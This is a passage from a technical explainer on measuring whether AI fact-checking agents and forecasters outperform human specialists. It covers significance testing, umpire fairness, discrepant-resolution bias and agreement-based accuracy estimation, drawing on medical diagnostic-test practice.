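Public records are likely to be in the model's training data, so the model may recall a building's height that human judges have to look up. That recall counts as accuracy if the model will label similar claims in use, but it is weaker evidence that the model will be accurate on claims about last month's events. To test the model on facts it is unlikely to have memorized, a tester can use records that appeared after its training data ends, or unpublished ones such as a laboratory's own measurements.

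### Questions whose answers nobody knows yet

The safest protection against memorised answers is to ask about the future. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that training can't contaminate a test whose outcomes are not yet known. This holds only if the model and the human judges both answer before the event. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses questions that were settled after the training data of every tested model ended, which is enough for a model working from memory. But a model with a search tool could look up the result if it were tested after the event.

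The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly puts the same questions to AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*)

where *b* is the probability that the AI team gave to the outcome that occurred and *p* is the probability that the professionals gave it. An average of −0.26 means that *b* was typically about 0.3% below *p*, a difference that chance easily explains (p-value 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team's average was −20.03, which corresponds to probabilities about 18% lower. So the professionals' lead nearly vanished in about a year.

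This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good. In the spring 2026 round, the AI team scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data were compatible with both a moderate lead for the professionals and a smaller one for the AI team. Which side does better also depends on whether teams or individuals compete. Wilson reports that in the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, but the winner of a single contest with many entrants has usually been partly lucky.

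The model and the humans must answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. But the superforecasters last gave answers in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and planned to question superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026. Metaculus's result is stronger evidence because its professional forecasters and AI systems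 answered the same new questions.

Forecasting tests a different ability from fact-checking. A forecaster weighs how often similar things happen, while a fact-checker finds and reads sources about something that has already happened. An AI system that predicts elections as well as a professional forecaster might still misread a table in a medical paper.

Someone must also establish the outcomes correctly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of 2025. AI agents running on Gemini 3 Pro got the outcome wrong. A lack of news is good evidence that a major event didn't happen, but an obscure addition to a list may not appear in search results. If an AI agent settles the outcomes, its mistakes enter the answer key, and a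 similar model may get credit for repeating them.

### The specialists and an AI agent on the same 143 claims

Before seeing any agent's verdict, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). They got the others wrong despite reporting high confidence. Errors in the answer key explain few of these mistakes. About a month after the project, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the answers (142 of 143). People tend to agree with an answer that has just been explained to them, but the specialists would probably have objected to many answers if the key had been poor.

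In later rounds the specialists reviewed the verdicts of AI agents, which raised their accuracy to 90.9%. A table about these rounds makes it possible to compare the unaided specialists with one of the agents. It gives the share of hidden claims on which the specialist was right or wrong at first, the agent was right or wrong, and the specialist was right or wrong after the review. Multiplying the shares by 143 and leaving out the specialists' final verdicts gives these counts:

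| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 64 | 40 |
| Agent wrong | 23 | 16 |

The agent was right on 104 claims (72.7%) and the specialists on 87. These totals match those from the first round of review, so the agent is SmolAgents, an open-source agent framework, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. That model came out in April 2025, so the comparison gives little idea of how accurate current models are, but it does show how to analyse such a test.

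The 64 claims that both got right and the 16 that both got wrong can't show which side is more accurate. The evidence is in the other 63, and if the two sides were equally accurate, each of those would be equally likely to go either way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If *b* is the number of claims that only the agent got right and *c* the number that only the specialist got right, the test statistic is

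(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 23)² ÷ 63 = 4.6

The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.03, so two equally accurate sides would produce a split at least this uneven in about 3% of tests. An exact calculation for 63 coin tosses gives about 0.04. The agent's lead of 12 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 23 points. Huang and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, so these calculations are not theirs.

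The test assumes that the 63 disagreements are independent, but the claims come from only 15 reports. A specialist who misunderstands one method may misjudge every claim about it in a report, and an agent that fails to find a key paper may do the same. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the test statistic by approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of claims per report, here about 9.5, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two claims from the same report. Each claim's result is 1 if only the agent was right, −1 if only the specialist was, and 0 otherwise. If *r* is 0.1, the statistic falls to 2.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.12. A correlation of just over 0.02 is enough to push the p-value above the customary limit of 0.05. Huang and colleagues take clustering into account in other comparisons by repeatedly drawing 15 whole reports at random, with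 replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. That is the right method here too, but it requires the individual results.

The test also included only five specialists, since there were fifteen reports at three per specialist. Even if the agent had beaten all five, an agent only as good as the specialists would either beat all five or lose to all five one time in sixteen. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that this agent did better than these five people on these claims, but weak evidence about specialists in general.

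The specialists and the agent were both wrong on 16 of the 143 claims, hardly more than the 15 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. This is encouraging because, if the same held for ordinary claims, each side could catch many of the other's mistakes.

### The mix of true and false claims

Huang and colleagues altered 120 of their 143 hidden claims to make them false and left only 23 true. A checker that always answered "unsupported" would have been right on 83.9% of them. It would have been more accurate than the agent, the unaided specialists, and even the specialists after their first review (80.4%). A single accuracy figure from this test is therefore hard to interpret.

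What the tester needs is the share of false claims that each side rejects and the share of true claims that it accepts. Accuracy on any mix follows from these two numbers. If *f* is the share of claims that are false, then

accuracy = *f* × (share of false claims rejected) + (1 − *f*) × (share of true claims accepted)

The published totals don't give the two shares for the hidden claims, but they limit what the shares can be. The specialists were right on 87 claims, of which at most 23 were true, so they rejected between 64 and 87 of the 120 altered claims, or 53% to 73%. For the agent, the range is 81 to 104, or 68% to 87%. The agent probably caught more of the altered claims than the specialists, but it may also have rejected many more true ones.

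The following table shows one division that fits all the published counts, and the accuracy it would imply if only 27% of the claims were false. That was the share among the test set claims that Huang and colleagues had not altered.

| | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Accuracy on the hidden claims | Accuracy if 27% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 64 of 120 (53%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 61% | 87% |
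| Agent | 91 of 120 (76%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 73% | 62% |

In this case the agent wins the test by 12 points but would lose by 26 on the more realistic mix. Other divisions fit the counts just as well, including some in which the agent leads on both mixes. But the agent does seem to have leaned towards rejection. The paper also gives the agent's accuracy on the full set of 621 test claims, its precision (the share of the claims it accepted that were supported) and its recall (the share of supported claims that it accepted). These three figures are consistent only if the agent rejected about 86% of unsupported claims and accepted about 58% of supported ones, which suggests that the paper swapped precision and recall for this agent. The specialists' leaning is unknown, so the published figures don't show who would have won on the more realistic mix.

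Even 27% is probably higher than the usual share of unsupported claims in such reports, because Huang and colleagues oversampled claims that an automatic checker had flagged. The checker was the same agent, SmolAgents on GPT-4.1. Oversampling flagged claims makes sense for finding errors, but it is a poor way to choose claims for comparing that agent with people, because the agent's own flags then partly determine which claims are in the test.

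Forecasting questions can be lopsided too. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring round resolved to No. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a type of question that almost always resolves to No, which is whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months. Someone who knows only that institutions are slow would do very well on these. Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster can still gain by giving every question a low probability of Yes.

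A test with equal numbers of true and false claims measures both shares well, and the tester can then apply the formula to whatever mix of claims is likely in practice. Twenty-three true claims are too few to measure a share well. If an agent accepts 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate of accepting true claims runs from roughly 37% to 77%.

### How many claims a test needs

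Because only disagreements carry information, the tester should plan for a number of disagreements and then work out how many claims will produce them. Let *q* be the share of disagreements that the more accurate side wins in the long run. To have an 80% chance of detecting its lead at the usual significance level of 5%, the tester needs about

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)))² ÷ (*q* − 0.5)²

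disagreements. For a split of 65 to 35, *q* is 0.65 and *n* comes to 85. The 63 disagreements between the specialists and the agent would reveal such a split only about two times in three.

The next table assumes that the model and the human judge disagree on 20% of claims.

| True split of disagreements | Disagreements needed | Claims needed | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 25 | 29 | 145 | 10 points |
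| 65 to 35 | 85 | 425 | 6 points |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 970 | 4 points |
| 55 to 45 | 783 | 3,915 | 2 points |

A test needs fewer claims when the two sides disagree more often. The specialists and the agent disagreed on 44% of the hidden claims, and at that rate about 195 claims would produce 85 disagreements. Accurate judges disagree less, so testing them requires more claims. If both sides are right about 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on fewer than one claim in ten, and it takes about 900 claims to produce 85 disagreements. Comparing the two sides separately on true and false claims requires enough disagreements in each group.

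Clustering raises these numbers further, so it matters how the tester spreads the claims across reports. Suppose there is enough money to check 400 claims and the correlation within a report is 0.1. Ten reports with 40 claims each give about as much information as 82 independent claims, while a hundred reports with four claims each give about as much as 308. More reports take longer to read, and specialists are expensive to recruit, but results from only a few reports and a few specialists may not hold for other topics and other people.

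## Settling the cases where model and humans disagree

Known-answer claims are easy to score, but a tester has to construct or find them, and they may differ from the claims people want checked. A tester can instead have the model and the human judges label ordinary claims, then find out who was right wherever their answers differ. Each of these claims is a *disagreement case*, and the *umpire* is whatever decides it, such as an expert, a public record, a laboratory test or a later event.

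As in a test on known-answer claims, only the disagreements affect which side is more accurate. If the claims are true-or-false, exactly one side is right in each of these cases. If the model is right in *b* disagreement cases and the humans in *c*, out of *n* claims in total, then

model's lead in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

Suppose the model and the human judges label 1,000 claims and disagree on 120. If an umpire finds the model right on 80 of those and the humans right on the other 40, the model's accuracy is higher by (80 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or four percentage points. The umpire has to check only the 120 disputed claims to establish this.

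### Claims with more than two possible labels

Fact-checkers often need a third label. The specialists who worked for Huang and colleagues could call a claim supported, contradictory (a reliable source refutes it) or inconclusive. With three labels, the model and the humans can disagree and both be wrong, so a human mistake no longer implies that the model was right. The formula for the lead still holds.

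For example, the model might be right in 45 of 100 disagreement cases, the humans in 25, and neither in 30. A tester who asks the umpire only whether the human label was correct will learn that it was wrong in 75 cases and may credit the model with all of them. If the whole set has 1,000 claims, this inflates the model's lead from two percentage points to five. The umpire should therefore assign each claim a label instead of judging whether the model or the humans were right.

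Merging labels changes which cases count as disagreements. For most of their scoring, Huang and colleagues combined "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported", so a specialist who chose one and an AI agent that chose the other no longer counted as disagreeing. Merging the labels makes sense if readers only need to know whether they can rely on a claim, but it ignores the difference between finding no evidence for the claim and finding evidence against it.

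Some disagreements are over claims that can't be checked. Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims taken from language models' answers, includes the statement that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s and labels it false. Huang and colleagues' agent called it true because of China's medal counts. When Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreement, they decided that "remarkable" was too subjective to check. Whoever settles the disagreements needs to be able to discard such claims, preferably without knowing which side would benefit.

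### How medicine replaces an accepted test

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against a *reference standard*, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. If the new test detects illness that the reference standard misses, each detection looks like a false alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that a new test may agree poorly with an imperfect older one because the new test is better or because it is worse. No statistical method can determine which is true from the two sets of results alone.

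Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose a way around this. They set out three principles:

1. Researchers should concentrate on the cases in which the old and new tests disagree.
2. Resolving these cases requires a fair umpire, which need not be perfect.
3. The umpire can be a consequence of the disease, such as how the patient fares or responds to treatment, but also a known cause of it or the result of another test.

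A *fair umpire* may err, but it must do better than chance and be as likely to recognise a correct answer from the model as from the humans. For factual claims, a later consequence, such as a journal's correction of a paper, might help settle a disagreement. The cause of an error can help too. If a Wikipedia article's edit history shows that a vandal introduced a figure, as apparently happened with the height of 70 Pine Street, that is evidence against the figure, whichever judge accepted it.

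Medicine has no settled procedure for applying these principles. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a reference standard. They derived a possible workflow from those 13. In this workflow, researchers first define what the standard is for, such as treating patients or doing research. Then they show that the current standard is imperfect, compare the candidates to replace it, and decide whether adopting a new one would improve patient care.

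Six of the 13 studies established a standard for a particular condition, and five of those used a *composite reference standard*, which combines several tests by a fixed rule. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of trichomoniasis, an infection that laboratory cultures sometimes miss. The researchers counted patients as infected if either a culture or a microscope examination was positive. Similarly, a tester could count a statement about a building as false if either the planning file or the architect's drawings contradict it.

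Such a rule helps only if each part can reveal errors in the others. Two news sites that copied the same press release are no better than one. The FDA adds that the rule must not depend on the new test's result. A tester who looks for a second source only when the model flags a claim would break this condition, because the model's output would affect the standard used to judge it.

### Cancers that appeared after the scan

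Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's AI system on 115,973 mammograms that British screening services had taken years earlier. They compared its decisions with those of the first human reader. To judge which was right, they checked whether doctors had diagnosed breast cancer within 39 months of the scan, as they had for 2,001 of the women.

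The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the others, compared with 95.2% for the human reader. It also flagged a quarter of the 336 cancers that were found between that screening and the next one.

Neither the AI nor the human readers decided which women had cancer, but the way cancers were found somewhat favoured the humans. Doctors found 876 of the cancers at the original screening because human readers had recalled the women for further tests. If only the AI flagged a woman, nobody investigated, so the flag counted as correct only if cancer was diagnosed within 39 months. The AI's true lead in finding cancer was therefore probably larger than the measured one. However, a later diagnosis can also make a flag count as correct when it was right only by chance. Among the interval cancers it flagged (those found between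 screenings), the AI marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the exact lesion in only 58.1%.

The result also shows why a tester should give more weight to disagreements where an error would do more harm. The percentages imply that the AI found about 210 more cancers than the human reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms. If every disagreement counted equally, the human reader would have been right in roughly 800 more cases. Few people would choose a screening method on that basis, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up appointment.

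A ranking of model and humans on one set of cases may not hold on another. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at two screening services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect any decisions, its recall rate at one of them was initially 11.3%, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. They had to change the score at which it flagged a scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, finds that the accuracy of AI working alone varies too much between studies to rely on the average in a new screening programme without testing the AI there.

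### How an umpire's mistakes affect the result

A fair umpire can make many mistakes and still identify the better side. Let *p* be the share of disagreement cases in which the model is really right, and *u* the share that the umpire decides correctly, whichever side is right. The share that the umpire awards to the model is

*w* = *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *u*)

The first part covers the cases in which the model was right and the umpire saw it. The second covers those in which the humans were right but the umpire sided with the model. Solving for *p* gives

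*p* = (*w* + *u* − 1) ÷ (2*u* − 1)

If an umpire who is right 80% of the time sides with the model in 65% of the disagreements, the model was right in (0.65 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (1.6 − 1) = 75% of them. A fair umpire's mistakes push the result towards an even split because the better side has more correct answers for the umpire to overlook. They don't change which side should come out ahead, as long as the umpire is right more than half the time.

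The umpire's mistakes make the result less precise. If the 65% comes from 100 disagreement cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 74%. Correcting for the mistakes widens the interval to 59% to 91%, even if the tester knows the umpire's accuracy exactly.

Unfairness is much more harmful. Let *m* be the share of correct model answers that the umpire recognises, and *h* the share of correct human answers. The umpire then awards the model

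*w* = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)

If the model and the humans are each right in half of their disagreements, an umpire who recognises 90% of correct model answers but only 60% of correct human ones will award the model 65% of the disagreements, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. With the fair umpire, the same score meant that the model had a large lead.

| Model really right in | Fair umpire (80% for both sides) awards the model | Unfair umpire (90% for the model, 60% for humans) awards the model |
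|---|---|---|
| 20% of disagreements | 32% | 50% |
| 35% | 41% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 65% | 77.5% |

With the unfair umpire, a model that is right in only 35% of the disagreements appears to be ahead of the humans. Checking the umpire's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because when the model and the humans are equally good, this umpire decides 75% of cases correctly, only slightly worse than the fair one.

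The bias can also favour the human judges, because experts who trained with them may share their misconceptions. If the experts recognise 90% of correct human answers but only 60% of correct model answers, and the model is right in 65% of the disagreements, they will side with it in only 42.5% of them. Their verdicts would hide a real supervision gap, and their agreement with the original judges would look like confirmation that the judges were right.

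The FDA is more sceptical of imperfect umpires than Glasziou and colleagues are. According to its guidance, an umpire that isn't itself a reference standard can provide little or no usable information about a new test. That is too strict if the aim is only to find out which side is better and the umpire is known to be fair. But the umpire's verdicts alone can't show whether it is fair, so the tester has to take steps to make it fair and then measure how fair it is.

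### Keeping the umpire fair

An umpire who knows which answer came from an AI may trust it too much or too little, so the tester should hide who wrote each one. Even without names, the umpire may guess the author if one explanation is a polished page with twelve links and the other is a hurried sentence. Putting both into the same format, at about the same length, makes guessing harder.

Huang and colleagues used a blind comparison to settle disagreements between their fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, and the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Experts received two packages without knowing their origin, one with SciFact's evidence and the other with the agent's reasoning and the abstract it had found. The experts had to say which explanation had better support, and why.

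The umpire should see evidence for both sides because an explanation can persuade even when it is wrong. Human judges often give only a label, so the tester should ask them for their reasons and sources before the umpire starts. The evidence also needs a cut-off date so that the umpire can tell whether a label was wrong or is just out of date. For example, one SciFact claim is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind its "true" label supported the claim, but DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer research with longer follow-up had found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

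The umpire should also have information the model didn't use. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, recommends that every study state whether its reference answers came from such information. An expert who only rereads the X-ray the AI read may repeat its mistake, as may an umpire who opens the same misleading web page as the model.

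In another of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, experts reviewed 30 disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and ExpertQA, a collection of expert-labelled answers to specialist questions, without seeing either side's verdict. They agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 of them. But the experts were allowed to use language models as well as search engines. If those models tend to make the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval, the review was biased in its favour.

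Adding more experts does not always settle a disagreement. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review of medical studies that use a panel when no reference test exists, reports that methods differ considerably between studies. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. Panel members should therefore record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

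The tester can measure the umpire's fairness with planted cases, which are claims with known answers presented as ordinary disagreements, with an argument for each side. The model's answer is wrong in some cases and the human answer is wrong in others. The tester estimates *h* and *m* from the umpire's success rates on the two groups. Both groups are necessary because an umpire that always sided with the model would get every case right if the model's answer were never wrong. The model's wrong answers should be ones it really gave, with its own arguments, because a clumsy invented mistake would make the umpire look better than it is.

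### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues built a procedure for settling disagreements into the way they produce ground truth. They call it Audit-then-Score, and it treats labels as provisional:

1. Specialists label every claim, which gives the first version of the answers.
2. An AI agent, the "challenger", checks the same claims.
3. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, the agent submits its verdict with its reasons and evidence.
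4. An "auditor" compares the agent's case with the existing one and accepts the change only if the new evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the answers, and only then does the agent receive a score.

The next challenger starts from the new version. In the experiment, the specialists who had written the original labels served as auditors and faced three successively stronger agents. Huang and colleagues tracked accuracy with the 143 hidden claims.

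| Round | Challenger | Claims that needed specialists' work | Accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents on GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the specialists and the agent disagreed on 63 hidden claims. The agent was right on 40 of these, and the specialists accepted 32 of its challenges. It was wrong on 23, and they rejected 19. So they recognised 80% of the agent's correct answers and 83% of their own, which is close to fair. This is surprising, because people judging their own work might have been expected to defend it. They didn't know how good the agent was, and had been told that both sides made mistakes. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 83% runs from about 63% to 93%.

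These verdicts also show how a fair adjudicator's mistakes can shrink the measured lead of the more accurate side. The specialists sided with the agent in 36 of the 63 disagreements and kept their own label in 27, a lead of 9 for the agent. The agent was actually right in 40 and the specialists in 23, a lead of 17.

The reason accuracy rose by 30 points is less clear. In each round the specialists saw a new agent's evidence, but they also had more time and another look at difficult claims. Huang and colleagues report no control group that had the extra time without an agent. The three audits together took about half as long as the original labelling, and specialists given only that extra time might have corrected some of the same errors. The stronger agents also came in later rounds, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better agent from that of another round.

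Some of the results suggest that the agents' evidence mattered. In the first audit, the specialists corrected 32 of the 40 errors that the agent had correctly challenged, but none of the 16 that it had also made. A second look alone should have led them to correct a few of those 16, but they may not have taken one, because the protocol sends only disputed claims to the auditor. A proper control would return the disputed claims to some of the specialists with the same extra time but without the agent's answers or evidence.

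Huang and colleagues also recalculated the results as if the specialists had audited only some of the disputes. Auditing a random three quarters of them in each round would have led to a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost the same as auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter would have led to 76.2%. Requiring an AI auditor to agree with the human before any label changed made accuracy slightly higher after the second audit and slightly lower after the third.

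Audit-then-Score improves labels, but they are not a neutral standard for comparing agents. Every challenge that the specialists accepted brought the labels closer to the verdicts of the agent that made it. DeepFact-Eval had two rounds of challenges, while GPT-Researcher, the most accurate rival, had none. DeepFact-Eval then scored 83.4% on the full test set, compared with 69.1% for GPT-Researcher with the same underlying model. Part of this lead may come from DeepFact-Eval's influence on the labels. The ranking is probably still right, because no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose labels came from neither agent. Huang and colleagues recognise that labels can drift towards the agents' tendencies, and plan a new expert review whenever changes add up to more than 5% of the verdicts.

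### Rechecking only the disagreements inflates the score

Resolving disagreements is a sound way to find out which side is more accurate, but it doesn't show how accurate either side is. Medical researchers used to recheck the cases in which a new test disagreed with the old one, correct the old results where necessary, and score the new test against the corrected results. They called this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that the recheck can only increase agreement, because it may turn disagreements into agreements but nobody rechecks the cases where the tests already agreed.

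The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical study of 220 patients. The new test agrees with the old one on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect umpire examines the other nine and finds the new test right on eight. If the researchers correct the old results accordingly, the new test agrees with them on 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right on only 212, or 96.4%, which is closer to the original figure than to the corrected one.

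Settling disagreements raises the new test's score even if the method used to settle them is no better than chance. If a coin toss settled the nine disagreements, it would favor the new test in four or five of them, and agreement would rise to about 98%.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, add that the corrected score is not always worse than the original. The original score counts the old test's mistakes against the new test, while the corrected score leaves out the mistakes both tests share. Which error is larger depends on the data.

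The same calculation works for the 143 hidden claims. The specialists and SmolAgents agreed on 80 of them, and were both wrong on 16 of those. If a perfect umpire had resolved only the 63 disagreements, SmolAgents would have scored 83.9% against the corrected labels instead of its true 72.7%, and the specialists' original answers would have scored 72.0% instead of 60.8%. The agent leads by about 12 points either way, because the 16 shared mistakes would be counted as correct for both.

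Huang and colleagues rechecked disagreements this way when they tested DeepFact-Eval on other collections. The table below shows their results beside the two examples.

| | Agreement before the recheck | Score after the recheck | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test in the FDA example | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| SmolAgents on the hidden claims, with a perfect umpire | 55.9% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
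| DeepFact-Eval on SciFact | 84.6% | 94.7% | unknown |
| DeepFact-Eval on Factcheck-Bench | 82.0% | 93.0% | unknown |

The SciFact figure rests on little direct evidence. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, Huang and colleagues decided that SciFact's evidence didn't support its label, and they counted all 12 in the agent's favour. But showing that a label lacks support doesn't necessarily show that the opposite is true. The other 17 cases went to the blinded experts, who sided with the agent in four, sided with SciFact in six and couldn't decide seven. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent would be right in the same share of all 17 cases as of the ten the experts decided, and credited it with seven. If the agent received credit for only the four disagreements that the experts decided in its favour, its score would be 86.7%.

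The researchers who built the agent reviewed its disagreements with the Factcheck-Bench labels themselves, although they relabelled the claims without seeing either side's verdict. The paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to faults in the collection, which would give the agent a score of 98%, but the main text reports 93.0%. Both figures assume the agent was right on all 164 claims where it agreed with the existing label. The recheck is good evidence that the collections contain errors, but the resulting scores are not reliable estimates of the agent's accuracy.

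### Checking a sample of the agreed answers

The remedy is to send the umpire a random sample of the claims on which the model and the humans agree. That is enough to estimate how many shared mistakes the rest contain.

Suppose a model and human judges label 1,000 claims and disagree on 200. An umpire who makes no mistakes finds the model right on 130 of these and the humans right on 70. The umpire also checks a random 100 of the 800 agreed claims and finds that both sides were wrong on eight, which suggests about 64 shared mistakes among the 800. The model's accuracy is therefore about (736 + 130) ÷ 1,000 = 86.6%, and the humans' is about 80.6%. Without the sample, a tester who assumed that all the agreed labels were correct would have reported 93% and 87%. The model leads by six points either way, and the umpire has checked 300 claims instead of 1,000.

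The sample of agreed claims has to be large enough to estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as the purpose requires. If 100 of them contain eight mistakes, the true error rate could be between about 4% and 15%, which would put the model's accuracy between 81% and 90%. Chance in the choice of the 1,000 claims adds further uncertainty. Checking 400 agreed claims instead of 100 would roughly halve the 81% to 90% range.

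Hawkins and colleagues show how much work sampling can save. In their invented example, 3,000 patients take a new test and an older one. An umpire examines 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results, and the estimated share of sick patients that the new test detects rises from 90% to 95.6%. Without the older test's results, the umpire would have had to examine about 1,450 patients instead of 800 to estimate this share as precisely.

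An umpire's mistakes cause more trouble when it checks claims on which the model and humans agree than when it settles their disagreements. If both sides are wrong on eight of 100 agreed claims and a fair umpire is right 80% of the time, the umpire will correctly reject about six of the wrong answers but also reject about 18 of the 92 right ones. The shared error rate then appears to be 25% instead of 8%. The formula for a fair umpire can correct this if *w* stands for the share of agreed answers that the umpire rejects, since (0.25 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.6 is about 8%. But the result depends heavily on the umpire's assumed accuracy. If the umpire was really right 85% of the time, the same 25% would imply that about 14% of the agreed answers were wrong.

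The FDA is therefore right to demand a reference standard when the aim is to measure accuracy. A tester with a limited budget can use ordinary experts to settle the disagreements and reserve the slowest and most reliable checks, such as obtaining the original records, for the sample of agreed claims. The umpire shouldn't know which claims were disputed, because an umpire who knows that the model and the humans agree has little reason to look hard for a mistake.

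## Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement alone

Known-answer tests and umpires both require someone to establish the truth about some claims. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the accuracy of the model and the human judges without this step, using only how often they agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, a judge with 95% accuracy agrees with a judge with 80% accuracy more often than two judges with 80% accuracy agree with each other. Higher accuracy therefore raises agreement, but shared errors raise it too.

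### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, which contain measurement errors even when nobody knows the true answer. Applied to true-or-false claims, their model has three kinds of unknowns: the share π of claims that are true and, for each judge, the share *t* of true claims and the share *f* of false claims that the judge accepts. The central assumption is that judges err independently of one another within the set of true claims and within the set of false claims.

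Under this assumption, the probability that judges 1 and 2 accept a claim and judge 3 rejects it is

π × *t*₁ × *t*₂ × (1 − *t*₃) + (1 − π) × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × (1 − *f*₃)

The method looks for the values that make all the observed answers most likely. It does so in steps:

1. Guess the truth of every claim, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's *t* and *f* as if the guesses were correct.
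3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step lets an accurate judge outvote less accurate ones. Suppose half of all claims are true, the model is right 95% of the time and two humans are each right 80% of the time. Both humans accept a claim that the model rejects. The probability of these answers is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032 if the claim is true and 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038 if it is false, so the model is slightly more likely to be right than the two humans. If a third such human also accepted the claim, the probability that the model was wrong would be 77%.

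Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, point out that the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall, and that it gives no confidence intervals. It also often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, consider implausible. Their software avoids this by using a weak prior assumption that judges do better than chance. Some such assumption is necessary anyway, because the solution would fit the answers equally well with "true" and "false" swapped throughout.

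### Three judges and one formula

The simplest case needs no repeated steps. Suppose half of the claims are true and each judge is as likely to err on a true claim as on a false one. With independent errors, the earlier formula for a model's score against human labels gives the agreement between any two judges with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂:

agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂)

Let *c* = 2 × agreement − 1, which is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Multiplying out gives

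*c* = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

Each pair's *c* is thus a product of one number per judge. With a model M and two humans, 1 and 2, multiplying the model's two *c* values and dividing by the humans' *c* cancels the humans' numbers:

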